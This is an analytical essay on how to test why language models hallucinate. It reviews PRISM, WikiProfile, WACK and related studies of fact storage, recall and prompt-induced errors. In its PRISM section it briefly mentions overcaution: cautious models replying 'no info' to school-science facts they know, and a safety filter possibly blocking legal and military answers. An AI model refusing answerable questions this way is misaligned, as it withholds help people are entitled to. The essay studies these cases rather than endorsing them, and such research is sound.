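Some wrong answers on such questions are also debatable. According to *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019), the estimated human ceiling on the original dataset was 80.5%, and two annotators agreed 79% of the time. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) give the example of "club" used for a social or sports club in one sentence and a decision-making body in another. Humans labelled the meaning as the same, while a model that draws a finer distinction labels it as different. When Zhou and colleagues gave six open models a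 list of possible meanings, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 81.0% on broad distinctions and from 67.7% to 71.9% on fine ones. The list may have helped by adding information about the word, by showing how finely to divide its meanings, or both. But their human evaluation also found that many apparent errors were disagreements about where one meaning ends and another begins.

Other questions about confused identities come from WhoQA, the dataset introduced in *Who's Who* (2024). It asks about people or things that share a name, and each question has between two and eight conflicting answers. It was designed to test whether models handle conflicts between sources openly and accurately. A model could fail because it confuses two people in its memory, or because it ignores some of the text it is given. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) treats ambiguous names more carefully, testing separately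 whether a model knows the different things a name can refer to and whether it picks the right one when a question requires it.

**Knowledge missing.** In 16 of the 22 subsets in this class, the questions are about fictional subjects, recent events or private information. The models are not supposed to know the answers, and the usual correct reply is "No_Info". A wrong answer means that the model failed to abstain, because it lacks the knowledge whether it answers correctly or not.

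Qwen2.5-72B's class score, an error rate of 8.61%, therefore combines excellent abstention with fairly poor specialist knowledge. The model got every question right in all 16 of these subsets, but its average error rate was 32% in the six specialist subsets, where it more often had to know something. If "No_Info" is the right answer throughout the 16 subsets, a program that gave this reply to every question in the class would have an error rate of at most about 27%.

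Questions about recent events also go out of date. A model trained in 2026 may well know about the Netflix deal, and PRISM would penalize it for answering correctly. This problem could already affect the published results. Grok 4.1 got only 51% of the text questions about recent facts right and Grok 4 got 72%, while every other model got more than 92%. The Grok models more likely invented answers than knew them, because Wu and colleagues chose events from after the officially disclosed training cutoff of the Grok 4 series, but the scores can't distinguish between the two.

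Another problem is that PRISM treats failure on one specialist subset, 52 questions from StrategyQA, as missing knowledge, even though the questions also test reasoning. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) introduced StrategyQA as a test of *implicit* multi-step reasoning. Answering the question in that title requires knowing roughly when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented, and recognizing that comparing the dates gives the answer.

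**Reasoning error.** Most of these questions have the advantage of supplying the facts. The reviewers had to ensure that any other knowledge a question required could be "assumed to be known to the model". But they did not test each model for this knowledge, and a competition math problem may depend on a theorem that a small model never learned.

There is also a question of what to call these failures. Every mathematics problem the model fails to solve adds to its hallucination rate, even if the model says that it could not find a solution. For code, the judge model gives up to 10 points each for correctness, completeness, efficiency and readability, and converts the total to a mark out of 5. Consider a program that passes every test but is somewhat slow and untidy, with marks of 10, 10, 6 and 6. It receives

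$$\frac{10+10+6+6}{40}\times 5=4,$$

which PRISM converts to a hallucination rate of 20%. Mathematics and code account for nearly half of Opus 4.5's reasoning-error score. The summarizing tasks fit the usual meaning of hallucination much better, because there the judge counts claims that the source text does not support.

**Instruction-following error.** A false answer to these questions can get full marks. The almond question asks why a 32-gram serving contains 396 calories, but even 32 grams of pure fat would have only about 290. A model can invent an explanation and still get full marks if it follows the instruction to avoid commas, because the answer key contains nothing about almonds. A prompt for the same subtype includes a worked example in which the model must multiply 8 by 9 without using digits or the letter E. The sample answer is "SIXTY-TWO" because the correct answer, seventy-two,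 contains an E. The example therefore teaches the model to obey the constraint by giving a false answer.

### Scores that need another explanation

Some scores in the detailed results are very hard to explain by the class they belong to. The clearest examples are for SciQ, a set of school-level science questions in the knowledge-missing class. Gemini 3 Pro got 26% of them right, Grok 4 30% and GPT-5.1 38%, while Llama-3-8B, a much older and smaller model, got 65%. Gemini 3 Pro is very unlikely to have known less school science than Llama-3-8B.

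The low scores may come from the instruction to reply "no info" if the model cannot verify a claim, because a cautious model might give that reply even for facts it knows. They could also come from a mismatch between the format of the replies and the answer key. If the questions use the same three options as the aspirin example, random guessing would score about 33%, so a lower score suggests a systematic cause. Reading a few dozen raw replies would probably identify it.

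Which model comes first depends on these 254 questions. Without SciQ, Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge-missing rate falls from 12.80% to 9.9%, and its overall score improves to 13.6%. Opus 4.5 would then come second, with an overall score of 13.8%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a similar anomaly in the knowledge-error class. It got 33% of the questions about law, crime and the military right, while every other model scored at least 80%. On religion it got 61%, while every other model scored at least 93%. These low scores could come from a safety filter that blocked answers on sensitive topics rather than from false knowledge.

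In one subset of the reasoning class, models have to extract an answer from a list of facts, such as which country Birbhum district is in when the list includes its country, India. Llama-3.3-70B got 99% right and Llama-3-70B, which is the same size, got 23%. That subset accounts for nearly all of the eight-point gap between their reasoning scores. Llama-3-70B may have found the right answers but written them in the wrong form.

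A subset on text structure, in the instruction-following class, shows the opposite pattern. All 24 models scored between 29% and 48%, and the strongest did hardly better than the rest. These models differ much more on other tests, so the answer key or the checking program may be faulty.

The labels of the three subsets on confused identities may have been swapped. The scores in the column labeled WiC are consistent with 298 questions, but the paper lists 196 questions for WiC and 298 for a WhoQA subset. The scores for the other two subsets don't match their listed sizes either, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from any one of the three.

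The 0.39-point difference between first and second place could easily be noise. Most questions were run at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the model's answers fairly random, and in the smallest subsets, which have 21 questions, one answer changes the score by almost five points. Wu and colleagues answer "yes" to a checklist question about reporting statistics such as error bars, but the results tables give a single figure for each model.

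The check on the judge model, GPT-4o, covers only code, which is a small part of its work. Five experts graded 100 code answers using the same instructions as GPT-4o, and their average differed from its mark by only 0.07 points out of 5, which is very close agreement. GPT-4o also had to find unsupported claims in summaries, simplified texts and dialogues, which make up 1,117 questions. The figures from HALoGEN suggest that a judge can be reliable on one such task and much less reliable on another.

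### The evidence about mechanisms

Wu and colleagues also looked inside some small models for signs that the classes correspond to different processes. The models' attention maps show how strongly a model weights each earlier token while it computes the next one. Attention was concentrated on the misleading words in a knowledge-missing case, but in a knowledge-error case it was spread out rather than concentrated on the evidence in the prompt.

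The two cases have different prompts, so the difference in attention might come from the wording. A better comparison would give the same prompt to a model before and after it had learned the fact. The cases also don't match the definitions of the classes very well. In the knowledge-error case, the prompt contradicts the model's memory, which is another meaning of the term. In the paper's example of missing knowledge, about Einstein's birthplace, the model's thinking includes the correct city.

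A second set of measurements found that refusing used more active neurons and more arithmetic operations than answering in four open models. For Qwen3-4B, the number of operations rose from 215.7 billion to 229.3 billion. The researchers suggest that a model has to do more cross-checking when it refuses, while a hallucinated answer can take less computation.

A much simpler explanation is that the refusal texts were longer. Models of this type perform nearly the same number of operations for every token, whether the task is easy or hard, so the total depends mainly on the length of the text. In all four models, from 1.7 to 14 billion weights, refusal raised the number of operations by 6.3% and the number of active neurons by almost exactly the same proportion. This is what one would expect if the refusal texts were about 6% longer. To find evidence of cross-checking, a researcher would have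 to compare texts of equal length.

### What the design achieves

PRISM can still narrow down the causes of some errors, usually at the level of a subset. When a model answers a question about an invented festival or a closed meeting, an evaluator can be almost certain that it had no stored fact to recall, so the error has to involve a failure to abstain. When a model reads that more people died in the afternoon but answers "last night", missing knowledge is a very unlikely cause.

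The length constraints are the best example of what separate subsets can reveal. Llama-3-8B obeyed every upper limit on length but only 23% of the lower limits, so it tends to write too little. Opus 4.5 obeyed 99% of the lower limits and 73% of the upper ones, so it tends to write too much. A developer could act on this difference, but a single score for instruction following would not show it.

The paper also publishes results for all 65 subsets, so readers can recalculate the averages and find the anomalies. A developer choosing a model to process documents could ignore the private and fictional questions and look at the reasoning subsets that supply a text. For this purpose, PRISM is more informative than a benchmark that reports one total. But its scores measure how well a model answers each kind of question, so a developer would need further tests to learn why the model failed.

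### Rules for building such a test set

A question's label, such as "instruction following", is a guess about why a model might fail, so the test set should include a way to check it. The simplest check is a second version of the question that removes one demand. Suppose a model answers 200 questions twice, once in plain text and once in JSON. It fails 50 in JSON, but gets 30 of those right in plain text. It also fails 5 in plain text that it got right in JSON, which gives some idea of how many answers change by chance. Subtracting those 5 from the 30 leaves roughly 25 failures caused by the format. If the evaluator had asked only the JSON version, all 50 might have counted as instruction-following errors. The control questions for TruthfulQA served a similar purpose.

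Each model also needs to be tested on the knowledge and formatting skills that a question assumes. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with 29 experts and asked whether each one measured what it was supposed to. If a benchmark requires world knowledge but isn't meant to measure it, they recommend first testing the model on that knowledge directly, then adjusting the score. For PRISM's reasoning class, this would mean asking about the theorem before setting the problem that depends on it. They also recommend testing separately whether a model can follow a demanding format, and allowing retries, so that a misplaced bracket doesn't lower its reasoning score.

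Abstentions should have their own column in the results. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that generates its questions from a database of linked facts, detects abstentions first and then checks the remaining answers. Questions that call for abstention should be in a separate category from questions that call for knowledge, and the category's name should describe the expected behavior, such as "private information, should decline". If the right answer is "No_Info" only because an event is recent, the question needs an expiry date, and the evaluator should compare that date with each model's training cutoff.

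A score is easier to interpret when the evaluator knows the worst and best scores that make sense. *The NCRI domains* describes tests of how well models reason with thinking switched off. Programs generate the questions at graded levels of difficulty, and each level has a "chance floor", the score expected from guessing. A floor for SciQ might have made Gemini 3 Pro's 26% stand out immediately. For tasks that depend on human judgment, such as deciding whether two uses of "club" have the same meaning, the evaluator also needs a ceiling based on how often people agree.

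Test builders should choose deliberately how to average the results. Weighting each subset equally makes sense if the topics matter equally, while weighting each question equally makes sense if the sample resembles real use. Publishing both averages would let readers see when the choice affects the ranking. The results should also include a margin of error. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

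Before publishing, someone should read the raw replies wherever a weak model beats a strong one by a wide margin, or where all models get nearly the same low score. In these cases, a faulty answer key, a blocked reply or an unclear instruction is most likely to look like a failure of memory or reasoning. They should also check some of the answers marked correct, because a program that looks only for commas will approve any explanation of why a handful of almonds has 396 calories, whether or not it is accurate.

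## Testing whether a fact is stored and whether it can be recalled

A model that never stored Bong Joon Ho's birthplace and a model that stored it but cannot recall it may both wrongly answer "Seoul". To tell them apart, an evaluator needs several questions about the same fact, and at least one should make recall as easy as possible. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark on this principle in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. It uses only a model's written answers, so it works for closed models, unlike methods that look for knowledge in a model's activations.

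### Six questions about one fact

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The test of this fact has four steps:

1. The model continues a passage from the band's Wikipedia article, which stops just before the answer, at the words "along with bassist".
2. The model reads the same passage, this time ending in a question that asks for the bassist's name.
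3. Without the passage, the model answers two *direct* questions, which ask for the bassist. One stays close to the article's wording and the other uses everyday language.
4. The model answers two *reverse* questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band, again in both wordings.

Steps 1 and 2 test storage. Step 2 is included because a model trained to answer questions may continue a passage plausibly without stating the fact. Thinking is off in both steps because a model that thinks might work out the answer instead of reproducing it. Steps 3 and 4 test recall, once with thinking off and once with it on. The model answers each question eight times in each setting, and a judge model marks the replies.

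Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used web search to check whether any had more than one possible answer. If any question about a fact did, the researchers dropped the fact. Reverse questions are especially hard to write. Many films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a question about one of them also had to name its director. The benchmark would probably not have included Bong's birthplace, because many people were born in Daegu and a question that narrowed them down to the director of *Parasite* would give away the answer.

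### From grades to a profile

For a question $q$ with $c_q$ correct and $i_q$ incorrect replies, the grade is

$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}.$$

Replies that are only partly correct, or that do not attempt an answer, count toward neither number. If $E_f$ is the pair of passage tasks for a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ is the set of four questions without the passage, then

$$f \text{ is stored if } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for at least one } q\in E_f,$$

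$$f \text{ is known if } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for every } q\in Q_f.$$

A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either task, because the passage does not contain the name "Bobby Paterson" and a model that usually writes it must have stored it. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions, because people may ask about the fact from either direction and in their own words.

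Calderon and colleagues call storage "encoding" and sort facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a model gives these replies about Love and Money (the counts are invented):

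| Question | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 3 correct, 4 incorrect, 1 other: $g=0.43$ | Not tested |
| Question after the passage | 7 correct, 1 incorrect: $g=0.88$ | Not tested |
| Direct, article's wording | 7 correct, 1 incorrect: $g=0.88$ | 8 correct: $g=1$ |
| Direct, everyday wording | 6 correct, 2 incorrect: $g=0.75$ | 8 correct: $g=1$ |
| Reverse, article's wording | 2 correct, 6 incorrect: $g=0.25$ | 6 correct, 2 incorrect: $g=0.75$ |
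| Reverse, everyday wording | 3 correct, 5 incorrect: $g=0.38$ | 5 correct, 3 incorrect: $g=0.63$ |

The fact is stored, because the model passed one of the two passage tasks. Without thinking, the model failed both reverse questions, but with thinking on it passed all four questions, so the profile is "recall with thinking". One more wrong reply to the last question would have lowered its grade to exactly 0.5, which does not pass, and changed the profile to "recall failure". Eight replies are enough for percentages over 2,150 facts, which Calderon and colleagues found to be stable to within about half a point, but someone diagnosing a single error should collect more.

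### What 13 models stored and recalled

The researchers tested 13 models released in 2025. Newer models have replaced the best of them, and Google's August 2026 summary of the study adds no others. These are the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Stored | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
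| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed mostly on recall. Thinking recovered 58% of the stored facts that Gemini 3 Pro could not recall directly and 64% of those that GPT-5 could not, compared with a range of 40 to 65% across models trained to think. For facts that had failed the storage test, thinking helped in only 5 to 20% of cases.

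Among the open Gemma models, the smallest, with one billion weights, failed mostly because it had not stored the facts. The largest had stored about three-quarters of them, and most of its failures were failures of recall. Of the facts each model had stored, the share it recalled directly rose from 6% in the smallest model to 24%, 37% and then 47% in the largest. These figures suggest that a larger size improved both storage and recall, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that it improves what a model stores but not necessarily what it can access.

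The strongest models, at least, had more trouble recalling rare facts than storing them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts, which came from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and 99.5% of the popular ones, which came from the most-viewed fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking reduced this gap from 21 points to 12.5. In the smaller Gemma models, storage differed much more between rare and popular facts, so adding training text about rare subjects might be a sensible fix for them but not for Gemini 3 Pro.

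### How much of the gap comes from the test itself

The test uses a lenient rule for storage and a strict one for knowledge, so it would find a gap between the two even if all the questions were equally hard. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each of the six questions correctly, with or without the passage, and gave eight replies per question, 99.7% of its facts would count as stored but only 79% as known. These figures are not very far from Gemini 3 Pro's.

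A stricter threshold helps to rule out this explanation. If a passage task counted only when every graded reply was correct, the imaginary model would appear to have stored just 31% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues in effect applied this rule when they raised the threshold to 0.99. The strongest models still appeared to have stored nearly all of the facts, so the passage does make their answers more reliable.

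The strict rule still greatly increases the reported number of recall failures. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it failed to recall 17% on the direct questions, 26% on the reverse questions, and 35% on at least one of the four questions. An evaluator whose users only ask direct questions, such as who the bassist is, should use the 17% figure.

A more serious worry is that the passage may let the model infer the answer. The median passage is 100 words long, and its details about time, place and people narrow the possible answers. The researchers tried to choose answers that could not be guessed, and the smallest Gemma model's low score suggests that most passages do not give the answer away. But a stronger model can infer more from the same clues. An evaluator could estimate how much by running the storage test on passages about events after the model's training cutoff, where any correct answer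 must be a guess.

The test can also miss a stored fact. A model may have learned the fact from another source and fail to continue the Wikipedia passage in the expected way. Some facts in the "inference without encoding" profile may therefore be stored facts that both passage tasks missed.

All the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favor when they choose training text. Even the least-viewed pages are Wikipedia pages, so a storage rate of 98% is very weak evidence that a model has stored facts from, for example, a company's product manuals. The method should transfer more easily than the numbers. An evaluator could write direct and reverse questions about passages from the manuals, though a full WikiProfile run on a frontier model costs about $500.

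### Reverse questions and the limits of multiple choice

A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when given B and asked for A. Researchers call this the *reversal curse*, and it affected nearly all the models on WikiProfile. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the direct form and 74% in the reverse form. With thinking, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link between A and B in both directions but cannot recall it from B to A. The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models, and there was little difference for the other four. The researchers therefore doubt the usual explanation, that the model never learned the link from B back to A.

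Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because multiple choice changes the task. The reverse question about Paterson lists four bands: Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Once the model has read "Love and Money", it can recall that band's bassist, as it learned the fact, and check whether the name matches, so it never has to recall the band from Paterson's name. The result shows that the model has stored something that can help it answer, but not that it has stored a link from Paterson to the band.

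Multiple choice tests *recognition*, which is easier than recall, and a model can sometimes find the answer by elimination. According to the direct question about Love and Money, the bassist joined former members of Friends Again. Two of the wrong options, James Grant and Stuart Kerr, are among those former members, so a model that knows who they were can rule out both.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, measured how often inference of this kind could produce a right answer. They gave six open models definitions and asked for the word. When a model failed in all 21 attempts, they tested whether it could pick the word from four options. In English, models that had failed recognized the word about 11 times as often as they did not. The researchers then replaced the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition fairly well. Models chose this decoy 28 to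 41% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They chose the right word, when it was available, 48 to 61 percentage points more often than the decoy, so fit with the definition does not explain most of the recognition. Still, an evaluator who uses multiple choice should include questions with the right answer removed, to see how often the model picks an option that is merely plausible.

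### Storing a fact without learning to retrieve it

Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model can be sure what the training text contained. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this problem in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training small models on invented facts, mainly the capitals of fictional countries.

The researchers trained two copies of Pythia-410M, an open model, in two stages. In the first stage, they trained one copy on a set of facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B"). They trained the other on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms, including questions and short commands. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new capitals from identical text that contained only statements. They then tested 300 of the new facts in several forms.

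The two copies completed the statements with 99.5% and 99.7% accuracy. When the prompt was written as a list item ("- Capital of X:"), which neither copy had seen in training, the copy trained only on statements scored 0% and the other scored 97.7%. The statement-only copy still scored 0% after four times as much training on the new facts. The two copies had learned the new facts equally well by every measure the researchers tried, so the difference must come from the first stage.

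The facts in the first stage did not need to be true. When every country was paired with the wrong capital, accuracy on the list form was still 64%. When the first stage covered currencies instead of capitals, accuracy was 90%. Training on the extra forms largely taught the model a way to retrieve facts, which it could then apply to facts it had only seen as statements.

This is strong evidence that a model can store a fact and still be completely unable to recall it, but it comes from models of at most 1.5 billion weights. Wording probably matters much less in commercial models, which are trained on questions in a huge variety of forms. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the article's wording and everyday wording in any of 104 comparisons. For such models, the direction of a question seems to matter more than its exact words, at least when both wordings are ordinary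 questions.

The experiment also shows a limit of the storage test. The copy trained only on statements would pass it almost perfectly. That copy also did well on close variants such as "The capital city of X is", but it scored below 4% on four other forms, including the list item and "X's capital is". A model may therefore fail to recall a fact that counts as stored when the prompt takes a less familiar form.

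### Giving the start of the answer

A hint shorter than a whole passage can also reveal a stored fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), the researchers began the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers at least two tokens long. Starting with a random token lowered accuracy, so the improvement depended on the token being correct.

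But the hint gives away part of the answer. If a model has to name a Korean city and its reply already begins with "Dae", it could guess between Daegu and Daejeon without having stored where Bong was born. To test for this, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. The four models they tested continued more confidently from the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases. Chance would give 50%, so the models often had some information about the answer, but many of the errors that the hint corrected may still have been lucky guesses.

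In a second check, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B reason through each question 16 times without the hint. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that giving the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all the model's errors. An error that both methods correct is a good candidate for a recall failure.

### Why thinking helps

When thinking turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model may have recalled a stored fact. But it may instead have inferred the answer from other facts, or thinking may have made its answers more varied, so that one happened to be right.

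More variety should produce only occasional successes. In models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking also increased the number of questions answered correctly nearly every time, which variety can't explain. The three larger Gemma models have no trained thinking mode, so the researchers told them to reason step by step. In this test, the instruction was a poor substitute for trained thinking. With it, the models answered more questions correctly at least once, but consistently answered fewer correctly.

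It is harder to rule out that the model infers answers by thinking instead of recalling them. The researchers point out that thinking recovered far more stored facts than unstored ones, as expected if it helps recall. But if some "stored" facts were really guesses from the passage, a model might also guess them by thinking. A better argument for recall is that each question needs only one fact, so there is usually little to infer.

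In a more direct test, Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the models were more likely to find the right answer at least once, and in some cases nearly twice as likely, so thinking helped them find answers that they missed in repeated tries without it. Thinking did not help more on questions labeled as needing several steps or reasoning than on simple ones. But only about a tenth of the questions had such a label, so this comparison is imprecise.

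In their filler experiment, the researchers replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated many times. Because a model might do better simply from being in thinking mode, they also tested inserting the sentence only once. The long filler worked better than the single sentence, so the extra computation itself made a difference. For example, when asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered 2019 without thinking. It was also wrong with the single sentence, but gave the correct year, 2018, with the long filler. On one set of questions, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

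To test whether related facts help, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any that linked the answer to the question. They then put the remaining facts in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length, so related facts help recall even when the model does no thinking. These controlled experiments all used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and how much extra computation and related facts each help may differ in other models.

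A model that fails to recall a fact with thinking on may still recall it with a different prompt or further training. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt tested four reasoning models on factual questions and found that the models recalled facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction that is unnecessary for math or coding. They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, can improve recall. The "recall failure" profile therefore describes a model with particular settings and training.

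### Missing facts and false ones

WikiProfile does not distinguish between a fact the model never learned and one it learned wrongly. It records an encoding failure whether the model always completes Bong's biography with "Seoul" or names a different city each time, so the replies contain more information than the grade.

An evaluator can begin by asking the question perhaps 20 times in several wordings and listing the wrong answers. If the wrong answers vary among Seoul, Busan and Incheon, the model is probably guessing. If nearly all are "Seoul", it becomes more likely that the model has stored a falsehood, but there are two other possible explanations.

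"Seoul" may be the model's default guess for anyone Korean. To check, the evaluator can ask the same question about other Korean directors, including an invented one. If the model also answers "Seoul" for the invented director, it can produce that answer without a stored fact.

The model may also have stored the right answer but recall a more familiar one instead. Xia and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a definition of "unilateralism", and it answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. Yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order they tried. When they told it that the word began with "u", it produced the right word in all 20 attempts, against none in 20 further attempts without the letter. Giving the same wrong answer every time therefore doesn't prove that a model has stored the wrong fact. The researchers call this case unusually clean, but across all the English words that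 models had failed to produce, the first letter raised the success rate by 50 points compared with simply trying again. Part of that gain may come from searching for any word that fits both the letter and the definition.

The best evidence that a model has stored a falsehood is an error that persists with every aid to recall. Suppose a model says Bong Joon-ho was born in Seoul when it continues his biography, when it thinks before answering and when the question is reworded, but gives varied and mostly correct birthplaces for other Korean directors. Then it has very probably learned the wrong birthplace for Bong. Thinking is unlikely to correct the error, but a correct biography in the prompt might.

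### Falsehoods from the model's own thinking

A model can store a falsehood that it didn't learn from human writing. Developers often train models with a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts a question several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, but training reinforces the whole text of a successful attempt, including any false statements in the thinking.

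Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn those statements. They trained six open models on factual questions, and took false statements from attempts that had reached the right answer. In their illustration, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after writing that the mountain is in Arizona. The researchers turned each false statement $h$ into a multiple-choice question and put it to copies of the model saved at different points in training. If $M_p$ is the last copy saved before the model trained on the statement, $M_T$ is the final copy, and $a(M,h)$ is 1 when a copy chooses the falsehood and 0 otherwise, the memorization score is

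$$m(h)=\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T}a(M_j,h)\;-\;a(M_p,h).$$

After training on a falsehood, the model chose it more often than just before, by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For false statements about questions that were not used in training, the increase was only 0.17 points, so a general change in the model's behavior does not explain the 4.83-point increase.

Models often write something false while thinking and then correct themselves, but they learned the statements they retracted nearly as strongly as those they didn't retract. The effect was largest for the hardest questions, probably because this kind of training strengthens successful attempts more when only one or two succeed. A second pass through the training questions did not generally remove the falsehoods.

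An increase of about five points is modest, and multiple choice probably makes it look more harmful than it is. The options apparently did not include the truth, so the scores show only that the model came to prefer one falsehood over others. In a second version of the test, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one option with "None of the above" and counted that as correct. This result is more worrying, because models became 7.23 points less likely to choose "None of the above" after training. They also found that the false statements became more probable as text when the model was given the question, but they caution that choosing a falsehood from a list does not mean the model would state it unprompted.

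The finding weakens any diagnosis that starts from a search of the original training text. If a model learned a falsehood during reinforcement learning, and web text contained neither the falsehood nor the truth, HALoGEN would classify the error as Type C, apparently made up. But the model would be repeating something it had learned, and only someone with its reinforcement learning records could find the source.

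## Testing whether the prompt causes the error

A model that has stored Bong Joon Ho's birthplace may answer "Daegu" to a plain question but "Seoul" when the user adds a false remark or demands a particular format. To test whether the prompt causes the error, an evaluator first confirms that the model gets the fact right under a neutral prompt. The evaluator then changes one feature of the prompt, asks again and counts the new errors. If errors rise by more than they would after a harmless rewording, the changed feature caused the extra errors.

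### The same facts with one change

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applies this design to Minerva-7B, a small open model. The study presents falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways, changing only how the prompt asserts the falsehood and keeping the question and the invitation to correct mistakes the same. The model gave 18 wrong answers out of 25 when the prompt took the falsehood for granted, and between one and four under each of the other four framings. Every framing covers the same 25 facts, so the difference can't come from some facts being harder than others, and it is far too large to be chance.

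In the *Parasite* case, "Since Bong comes from Seoul" would presuppose the falsehood, while "A friend says Bong comes from Seoul" would only report it. The test covered only twenty-five facts and one small model, so we can't predict from it how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the design is easy to copy.

### The WACK procedure

The best-known version of this test comes from Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They call it WACK, for "Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge". It has three steps:

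1. The model answers each question six times under a neutral prompt, which begins with three example questions and their correct answers. One of the six answers is *greedy*, meaning that the software always picks the most probable token. The other five involve some randomness (a temperature of 0.5).
2. If all six answers are wrong, the question gets the label HK⁻, for a hallucination caused by lack of knowledge. If all six are right, the model counts as knowing the answer. The procedure drops everything in between.
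3. The model answers the known questions again under an altered prompt. A wrong greedy answer gets the label HK⁺, for a hallucination despite knowledge.

The researchers used four altered prompts. "Truthful" adds an instruction to be factual and precise. "Persona" rewrites the request in the voice of an invented character. "Alice-Bob" is a story, with spelling mistakes, about two students taking a hard test with a pass mark of 50%. The weaker student gives the answers. "Snowballing" replaces the correct examples with wrong ones, such as naming helium as the element with the symbol H.

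They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two sets of trivia-style questions. These are the shares of known questions that the models got wrong, from the lowest of the three models to the highest:

| Altered prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

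In the "Truthful" row, Llama changed Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after being told to be accurate. The instruction may have contributed very little to this change, because there are two other reasons to expect errors here.

The neutral prompt has three examples and the "Truthful" prompt has only one, so two features changed at once. The test also keeps only questions that the model has just answered correctly, so any change to the prompt can produce new errors but not new correct answers. Some of the "known" answers will be unreliable, because a model that answers a question correctly in 90% of random samples still has a 59% chance of getting five out of five.

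The figures for the first three prompts are similar, which suggests that almost any rewording would produce most of these errors. Snowballing is more informative because it has the same number of examples as the neutral prompt. For each model, it produced 4 to 15 percentage points more errors than the "Truthful" prompt. This is fairly good evidence that wrong examples mislead the models.

An evaluator can measure the background rate directly by asking the known questions again under a second neutral prompt, with different examples. If $e$ is the share of known questions that the model then gets wrong, the effect of the change is

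$$\Delta = e_{\text{changed prompt}} - e_{\text{second neutral prompt}}.$$

It also helps to run the changed prompt on questions the model got wrong at first, in case the change corrects as many answers as it makes wrong.

### What the corrective prompt shows

Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by adding an instruction to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the questions and the altered prompt. It corrected at most 3.2% of the errors labeled as lack of knowledge. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of error need different fixes, since prompting can only bring out knowledge a model already has.

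The conclusion is sensible, but the gap between the two figures exaggerates the evidence for it. The model usually answers the questions in the first group correctly, so almost any further change to the prompt should restore some of the right answers, whereas it got the questions in the second group wrong six times in a row. A control with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how much of the repair came from the instruction's meaning.

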